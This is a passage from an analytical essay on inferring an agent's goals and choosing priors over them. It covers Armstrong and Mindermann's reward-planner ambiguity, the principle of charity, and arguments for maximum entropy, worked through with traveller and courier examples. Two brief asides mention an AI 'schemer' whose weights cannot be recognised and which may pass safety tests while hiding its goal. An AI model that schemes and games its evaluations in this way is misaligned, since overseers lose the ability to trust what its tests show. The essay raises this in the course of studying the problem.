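Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more serious problem. All four of the observer's priors assume that the traveller walks towards what he wants. Real people make systematic mistakes, so she may have to infer his reward function together with his *planner*, the process that turns rewards into behaviour. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person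 would do in every situation, and ask whether favouring simpler pairs would lead her to the right one.

They prove that favouring the shortest description wouldn't rule out some absurd pairings of what a person wants with how he chooses. These include a person who wants nothing and simply behaves that way, a person whose only reward is for doing exactly what he does, and a person who hates doing it and always chooses the worst action. Each description is the behaviour itself plus a short addition. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter. The proof assumes a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. Someone could invent a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest description, but they would have to know beforehand which pair that was.

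They also prove that reversing both the rewards and the planner adds very little complexity. "He wants coffee and takes the best route to it" and "he wants to avoid coffee and takes the worst route" predict the same behaviour. If the reversal takes three extra bits, the reversed reading has one eighth of the weight of the ordinary one. The expected value of the coffee is then 7.8 instead of 10, even when the traveller is standing at the café counter, and watching him for years wouldn't change that. Two reward functions also fitted all the behaviour in the warehouse, but a run in the rebuilt warehouse could separate them. A new building doesn't help here, because the two readings predict the same behaviour there too.

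Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They argue that an account of human error needs a great deal of detail. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. The conjecture is plausible, but the proved results already supply most of the objection, since a prior that can't separate a goal from its opposite is a poor guide to what anyone wants.

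### Charity

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about likely rewards and reasonable behaviour that no observation could have taught them.

Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion about language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker whose language nobody has translated. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what he believes at the same time, and almost any meaning will fit if she credits him with strange enough beliefs. Davidson's solution, the principle of *charity*, is for her to assume that the speaker is mostly right by her own standards. Davidson didn't regard this as generosity, because he thought she couldn't begin interpreting without it.

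David Lewis extended charity to desires in a 1974 paper with the same title. He held that an interpreter should assume a person wants what he ought to want, which in practice means what the interpreter wants or would want in his place. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis added that some contents are more natural objects of desire than others. We assume that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life unless he was born on a Monday. This is close to a simplicity prior, but Lewis thought the world determines which properties are natural, whereas a bit count depends on the choice of language.

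Charity solves the reversal problem. Nobody would want to avoid coffee and then walk up to the counter, so the observer can dismiss that reading before she sees anything. Charity helps less with the choice between the café and the bakery. An observer who would want coffee in the traveller's place might give the café a probability of 0.8 in the corridor and expect the coffee to be worth +6, while her colleague, who never drinks it, expects a loss. They then violate Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, unless their own tastes count as information about the traveller. To some extent they do, since people resemble each other, but counting travellers' choices is a better way to use that resemblance. Charity is also least reliable for agents unlike the interpreter.

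### Whether he has a goal at all

The observer could first ask whether the traveller has a goal at all. Orseau and colleagues give equal prior probability to two explanations of a moving triangle: it is an agent trying to reach a balloon, or it is a device that reacts mechanically to whatever is in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favoured the agent by about 940 to 1. An observer would have needed a prior for agents of less than one in 900 to conclude that the triangle was a device, so the choice of equal priors made little difference.

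The prior over the agent's goals mattered far more. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to another. A model that allowed goals to change favoured the agent by a factor of about e³⁴, while a model with one fixed goal favoured the device by a factor of about e²⁸. Both models treated all four balloons equally and differed only in whether the agent's goal could change.

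*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses no prior over goals. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how well a goal predicts what a system does. For a given utility function, the paper considers Boltzmann models at every level of reliability, from random choice to perfect optimisation, and takes the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is the average log probability that this model assigns to the behaviour, minus the average for a uniform guess.

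In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, then moves left or right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2 ≈ 0.69, one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. Because they try every level of reliability, doubling the utility of cheese leaves the score unchanged. When the utility function is unknown, they use whichever candidate best predicts behaviour.

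The maximum entropy part of this measure is a behaviour model, like the one for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, so the measure can't replace a prior over goals. If the traveller could turn back at any point in the corridor but always walks on, he scores 0.69 per step for each of the two goals, the café and the bakery. He is as goal-directed as the measure allows, but the observer still doesn't know whether to fetch the coffee. The measure also gives a goal and its reverse the same score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too.

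### Keeping several priors

An observer who can't choose between the four priors could keep them all. Her probability for the café in the corridor then ranges from 0.22 to 0.67, and the expected value of fetching the coffee ranges from −5.6 to +3.3. The best-known rule for such cases, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, is to choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Under this rule she should leave the coffee, because fetching it has a lowest expected value of −5.6 and doing nothing is worth 0 under every prior.

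The set must exclude extreme priors for her to learn anything. After five steps towards the exit, the exit's probability ranges from 0.78 to 0.98 across the four priors. If she had admitted every possible prior, the range would have started at 0 to 1 and stayed there even after a thousand steps.

Worst-case reasoning guarantees little when the goals are unrestricted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the loss compared with the best action. If an agent's rewards are completely unknown, any way of acting for it has, under some reward function, at least half the largest possible regret. In the coffee example, the regret is 10 for fetching coffee when he wants the bakery, or for not fetching it when he wants the café. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 5 in both cases, exactly half the maximum, and no other plan guarantees less. Equal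 probabilities would also permit a coin toss, and minimax arguments for maximum entropy build on that connection.

She might prefer to average the priors, much as Lazzati and Metelli average over rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) tries to prepare an agent for tasks not yet specified, and it considers several priors over reward functions, all meant to be uninformative. One gives every state an independent random reward, another gives neighbouring states similar rewards, a third rewards a single random state, and a fourth rewards several states with random weights. Because these priors describe very different kinds of task, the paper also mixes them.

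Mixing lets behaviour favour one prior over another. If the traveller's observer gives each of her four priors a weight of 1/4, the corridor raises the weight of the frequencies to 0.36, because the two shops had a combined probability of 0.9 under them. It lowers the weight of the simplicity prior to 0.17. The coffee is then worth −1.4, whereas a plain average of the four values in the table would be −0.6. The observer still has to choose the initial weights, and the corridor doesn't change the odds between the café and the bakery *within* each prior.

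She could also call out and ask him. If he answers truthfully, she fetches the coffee only when he wants it. Before subtracting anything for the trouble of asking, this is worth 5 on average under the equal and group priors, 2.2 under the frequencies and 6.7 under the simplicity prior. That is 5, 2.2 and 3.3 more, respectively, than the best she could do without asking. Asking is therefore her best choice under all four priors as long as the trouble reduces its value by less than 2.2.

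## What could justify one prior over another

Calling out to the traveller made the choice between the four priors unimportant, but an observer who can't ask needs a reason to prefer one. Supporters of maximum entropy have offered three main arguments. They are easiest to compare using the courier, who is going to a shop 1, 2 or 3 km away and whose trips average 2.5 km. Every distribution with that average has the form (t, 0.5 − 2t, 0.5 + t), where t, the probability of the nearest shop, lies between 0 and 0.25. Maximum entropy selects t = 0.116.

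### The distribution that can arise in the most ways

The oldest argument comes from physics and counts the ways each outcome can occur. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) illustrates it with five throws of a die that add up to 19. The numbers 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can come up in 120 orders, but 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 in only five. If every order is equally likely, the first set is 24 times as probable as the second, although both have the same average.

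The number of orders is called the *multiplicity*. If the courier makes n trips, of which n₁, n₂ and n₃ go to the three shops, it is

W = n! / (n₁! n₂! n₃!)

For large n, log n! is approximately n log n − n. Putting this into the formula and writing pᵢ for nᵢ/n gives

log W ≈ −n Σ pᵢ log pᵢ = nH

Over many trips, a small difference in entropy therefore becomes an enormous difference in the number of possible orders. Among the ways to make 100 trips averaging 2.5 km, 12 trips to the nearest shop, 26 to the middle one and 62 to the farthest has the most orders, about 150 million times as many as 50 each to the middle and farthest shops. Over four trips, the advantage is slight. Two trips each to the middle and farthest shops can come in six orders, while one to the nearest and three to the farthest can come in four.

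The observer usually wants to know about one trip, not a hundred. In 1962, Graham Wallis gave Jaynes a version of the argument that covers a single trip. The observer divides her probability into many small equal pieces, imagines tossing them blindfolded into three buckets of the same size, one per shop, and discards any result whose average isn't 2.5 km. The most common remaining result is the maximum entropy distribution. This version needs no notion of uncertainty or information, but the tosses don't correspond to anything the courier does. Making the buckets the same size also amounts to choosing an equal base measure.

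An observer with a real series of trips to count doesn't need imaginary buckets, but her count has to match how the courier behaves. Korbel stresses that counting leads to the usual entropy only if the draws are independent and every order has the same weight. One of Korbel's counterexamples is a process whose options shrink. Suppose the courier starts each round at a random shop, keeps moving to a randomly chosen nearer shop, and begins a new round after reaching the nearest. Korbel's formula then gives the three shops, from nearest to farthest, 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182 of his visits. With no constraints, the observer would assign one third to each. If she learned that the average visit is to a shop 1.64 km away, maximum entropy would give her 0.532, 0.299 and 0.168, which is close but still wrong.

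Goals often fail the independence condition too. People who travel together share a destination, and a thousand copies of one trained network share whatever goal it has, so the copies count as a single draw.

### Shore and Johnson's axioms

John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a different route in 1980. They considered any rule that selects a distribution by maximising some quantity under constraints, and asked what the quantity must be if the rule is to be consistent. Korbel lists four demands, here applied to couriers:

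- *Uniqueness.* The same information always leads to one distribution.
- *Invariance.* Renaming the shops changes only the names attached to the probabilities. For a continuous unknown, such as the exchange rate between time and money, the base measure has to change along with the variable.
- *Subset independence.* If the courier might visit shops or offices, news about how he chooses among the shops doesn't affect the proportions among the offices.
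- *System independence.* An observer with separate information about two couriers reaches the same conclusions about each, whether she considers them one at a time or together.

Subset independence concerns only the proportions within each group, so it allowed the dispatcher's remark about the station and the airport to lower the probability that the taxi was on duty.

Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, retrace the proof. The first three demands already imply that the quantity is equivalent to a sum with one term per possibility, Σ g(pᵢ). Maximising this sum for a single courier with a fixed average distance gives

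g′(pᵢ) = a + b fᵢ

where fᵢ is the distance of shop i. For two couriers with separate averages, the condition on the probability that one goes to shop i and the other to shop j is

g′(pᵢⱼ) = a + b fᵢ + c fⱼ

Shore and Johnson took system independence to mean that this joint probability is the product of the separate ones, pᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ. The function g′ must then turn products into sums, up to a constant. The logarithm is the only smooth function that does this, so g(p) is −p log p apart from terms that don't affect the maximum.

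### Uffink's family of rules

Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, replied that such proofs are flawed or assume too much. The disputed step is the product. System independence, as worded, requires only that the observer's conclusions about each courier stay the same, and says nothing about how the two are related. Jizba and Korbel state Uffink's theorem that, on this weaker reading, she may maximise

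U_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. These rules give the same distributions as maximising the *Rényi entropies*, a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Ordinary entropy is the limit as q approaches 1.

With q = 2, the courier's three probabilities become 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. Walking to the farthest shop costs €6 for a possible €10. The walk was just worth making at a probability of 0.616, but at 0.583 it loses €0.17 on average.

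With two couriers, the rules differ in a stranger way. Suppose each courier averages 2.25 km and the observer uses q = 2. She gives each a probability of 0.208 of going to the nearest shop. If she then learns that one has gone there, her probability for the other falls to 0.133, though she has been told of no connection between them. With ordinary entropy, learning where one went would not change her probability for the other.

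The physicist Steve Pressé and colleagues regard links like this as biases that the data don't warrant. Jizba and Korbel answer that having no information about a link is different from knowing that there is none. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023) make the same point in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, arguing that an observer who assumes independence without evidence for it no longer meets Jaynes's own aim of being maximally noncommittal.

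Maximizing ordinary entropy can also produce links that the data don't require. In an example from quantum physics, Jizba and Korbel fix the average result of a joint measurement on two particles. For some averages, ordinary maximum entropy implies that the particles are entangled, a connection stronger than any everyday correlation, even though an unentangled state fits the same data. Rules with q of 2 or more avoid this mistake.

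Uffink is right that consistency alone doesn't force anyone to use ordinary entropy. But setting q to 2 commits the observer to a particular negative link between the couriers, whose size comes from the formula. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha, 2021) defends the logarithmic form partly on the ground that independence has a privileged role in science. Independence seems the better default for two agents with no known connection.

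If agents are probably connected, the observer should describe how. Two couriers from one firm might divide the shops between them or both serve the busiest one, and a single value of q can't express that difference. *Generalized Maximum Entropy: When and Why You Need It* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025) recommends the wider family for strongly correlated systems, in which the number of possible states doesn't grow exponentially with size. Somazzi and Garlaschelli want to learn q from data, but an observer who meets one agent once has no data to learn it from.

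### The smallest worst-case loss

The third argument is about limiting the loss from a poor prediction. Suppose the observer announces a probability q(x) for each shop x, and her loss is −log q(x) when the courier arrives at shop x. This *logarithmic loss* is small when she gave the actual shop a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that announcing the maximum entropy distribution minimises the largest expected logarithmic loss she could face under any distribution that the constraints allow. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a short proof and extends the result to other losses.

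If the observer announces the maximum entropy probabilities for the courier, 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, her loss is 2.15 at the nearest shop, 1.32 at the middle one and 0.48 at the farthest. The loss falls by the same amount with each kilometre, so the expected loss depends only on the average distance and is 0.90 for every distribution that averages 2.5 km. The maximum entropy distribution is one of these. If it is the true one, any other announcement has an expected loss above 0.90, because expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the announced probabilities are the true ones. Every other announcement therefore has a worst case above 0.90.

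This gives the observer a guarantee. An equal forecast always has a log loss of log 3, or 1.10, per trip. Over any 20 trips that average 2.5 km, the maximum entropy forecast gives the actual sequence about 50 times as much probability as the equal forecast. But the guarantee depends on the constraint, and if the courier's real average is below about 2.26 km, the equal forecast does better.

Few people pay logarithmic losses when they misjudge someone's intentions. Grünwald and Dawid show that every loss has an entropy of its own, which is the lowest expected loss that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve. Under fairly general conditions, maximising *that* entropy leads to the decision with the smallest worst case. For the courier, different losses select very different distributions:

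| What the observer pays | Entropy to maximise | Nearest, middle, farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the log of the probability she gave the actual shop | ordinary entropy | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 |
| Brier score: the squared errors of her three probabilities, added up | 1 − Σpᵢ² | 0.083, 0.333, 0.583 |
| 1 if she names the wrong shop, otherwise 0 | 1 − the largest pᵢ | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| The square of her error in guessing the distance | variance | 0.25, 0, 0.75 |

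The Brier score leads to the same distribution as Uffink's rule with q = 2.

A mistaken attempt to help can have yet another cost. Suppose the observer can clear a space for the courier at the farthest shop. This costs her nothing if he is going there, €1 if he is going to the middle shop, and €6 if he is going to the nearest, because she has blocked his way. Standing aside always costs €1. Under the maximum entropy distribution, clearing the space has an expected cost of €0.97, so she should do it. But if the true probabilities are 0.25 for the nearest shop, 0 for the middle and 0.75 for the farthest, which also give an average of 2.5 km, the expected cost is €1.50. She should therefore stand aside if she wants to minimise the worst expected cost. The distributions with the greatest entropy for this loss all give the nearest shop a probability of at least 0.125, slightly more than the 0.116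 that ordinary entropy gives it.

The minimax argument therefore supports ordinary entropy best where logarithmic loss is the natural measure. Grünwald and Dawid mention data compression and gambling for long-run growth as examples. They say they neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy. They warn that minimax reasoning has its own problems and that their general version of maximum entropy also conflicts with Bayesian updating.

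One problem is that minimax reasoning prepares for the least favourable distribution, as if an opponent had chosen it, but the courier doesn't pick a shop to spoil anyone's forecast. Such caution makes more sense against a negotiator who gains by hiding what he wants. But he may also manipulate the average that the observer uses as her constraint.

### What could supply the base measure and the constraints

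All three arguments apply only after the observer has chosen a base measure and constraints. Suppose she gives the near address a weight of 2 because it houses two shops. She then imagines two buckets there, starts Shore and Johnson's calculation from the doubled weight, and measures her logarithmic loss relative to that weight. Each argument then supports 0.143, 0.214 and 0.643 instead of the original figures. Grünwald and Dawid point out that changing the base measure changes the whole decision problem. Uffink's objection to treating sample averages as expected values also applies to all three arguments.

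The strongest reason to choose one prior over another is knowledge of the process that gave the agent its goal. If the courier's firm assigns shops by lot, the observer should give each shop equal weight. If it assigns parcels by lot and the near address receives twice as many, she should give that address twice the weight. She needs a description of the process and some evidence that it produces goals in the proportions she expects. Researchers had both for the functions that neural networks compute, because they knew how the starting weights were drawn and could compare random networks with trained ones. They have only the description for a network's goals, because nobody can yet recognise all the weights that would produce a schemer. We have neither a description of the process that would have given a designer of the universe its goals nor evidence about which goals that process tends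 to produce.

She can measure frequencies without understanding the process, by counting similar agents whose goals later became known, as a courier's does when he arrives. How many she needs depends on the decision. Suppose couriers like this one go to the farthest shop 61.6% of the time. She would need about 3,600 trips to put that figure two standard errors above the 60% that justifies a €6 walk, but only about 20 to put it two standard errors above the 40% that justifies a €4 walk. She can't measure frequencies for the first agent of its kind, or when no behaviour would ever reveal the goal, as with the traveller who might want coffee or might want to avoid it and always choose badly.

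An observer can use a symmetry instead of a count to justify equal probabilities. Jaynes's transformation groups rely on symmetries between problems, and for a list of goals the relevant symmetry is a swap of two of them. She needs evidence that the swap would leave everything that influences the agent's choice unchanged. The mirror-image paths around the obstacle nearly met this condition, and 47.5% of the walkers went left. A café and a bakery don't meet it, because they differ in price, smell and opening hours. An observer who knows only their names may find the two interchangeable, but this symmetry is in her knowledge and not in the traveller. It supports equal probabilities only if she already accepts the principle of indifference.

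She can also check how well a method has worked before. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The observer could apply maximum entropy to several hundred couriers with different averages and check where they went. With 100 forecasts of 60%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so she would probably notice if the true rate were 45%. This tests the whole method, including her list of goals and her choice of constraints. It requires many comparable cases with known outcomes, which a single encounter with an unfamiliar agent doesn't provide.

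Calibration is also a weak test by itself. Suppose half the travellers at a station want the café and half want the bakery. A forecast of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, even if all the commuters want the café and all the tourists want the bakery. Under logarithmic loss, this forecast loses 0.69 per traveller, while an observer who could tell commuters from tourists would lose nothing. Calibration about behaviour also doesn't imply calibration about goals. Someone who predicts that an AI system will pass its safety tests may be right thousands of times without learning whether it is a schemer.

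### One right prior, many, or none

*Objective Bayesians* hold that an observer's evidence largely determines what her probabilities should be. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, state three norms. Her degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. They should also be calibrated, which means matching whatever she knows about physical chances or frequencies. Where that knowledge doesn't settle her degrees of belief, she should "equivocate sufficiently", which means spreading her belief fairly evenly over the basic propositions she can express.

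On this view, an observer who has counted travellers must use the counts, and she equivocates only over what they leave open. This answers the complaint that maximum entropy makes people ignore experience. The minimax theorem gives a reason to equivocate, since a bold forecast without evidence risks a large loss. For goals, the view's weak point is that it depends on which propositions the observer can express. An observer who has one word for the near address will equivocate differently from one who has a name for each shop inside it, just as Halpern and Koller's reasoner did with "colourful" and the three colours.

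*Subjective Bayesians*, such as Savage and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, reply that no prior is privileged. Probabilities need only be *coherent*, meaning that they don't commit anyone to bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives the three shops 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 is incoherent, because she would pay €11 for three tickets of which exactly one will pay out €10. But probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 are as coherent as a third each.

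Subjectivists are open about where priors come from, and coherent observers can come to agree when behaviour is informative enough. But their standard is very permissive about a person's intentions. Someone who begins 98% sure, without any evidence, that a stranger means to rob her breaks no rule, even though the stranger may suffer for it. Many subjectivists therefore accept that known chances and frequencies should guide belief. That brings them close to Williamson and Landes on calibration, so they mainly still disagree about whether anyone has to equivocate.

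Others hold that ignorance calls for no single prior. From the courier's average, the observer can infer only that the probability of the farthest shop is between 0.5 and 0.75. A chance to gain €10 there is therefore worth between €5 and €7.50. She should walk if walking costs her less than €5 and stay at home if it costs more than €7.50. Between those amounts, her evidence doesn't determine what she should do. With the maximum entropy prior, the same evidence gives the chance a single value of €6.16.

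The usual objection is that she still has to act when the walk costs €6. If she goes by the worst case, she stays at home, as she would if she were certain that the probability was 0.5. But the set differs from that single prior when she sells. If she already owned the chance and someone offered to buy it, the worst case for selling would be a probability of 0.75, so she would ask for €7.50. An observer with one prior would name the same price for buying and selling.

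The minimax argument for maximum entropy starts from this same set of distributions. An observer who knows how bad each mistake would be can minimise the worst-case loss directly, as she did when deciding whether to clear a space for the courier, without picking a single distribution. She needs a single distribution if she wants to apply Bayes' rule in the ordinary way when the courier reaches the next junction, or if she has to give a forecast to people whose losses from mistakes she doesn't know. A loss function that rewards honest probabilities is then a sensible substitute for the unknown losses. But logarithmic loss and the Brier score both reward honest probabilities, so she still has to choose between 0.616 and 0.583.
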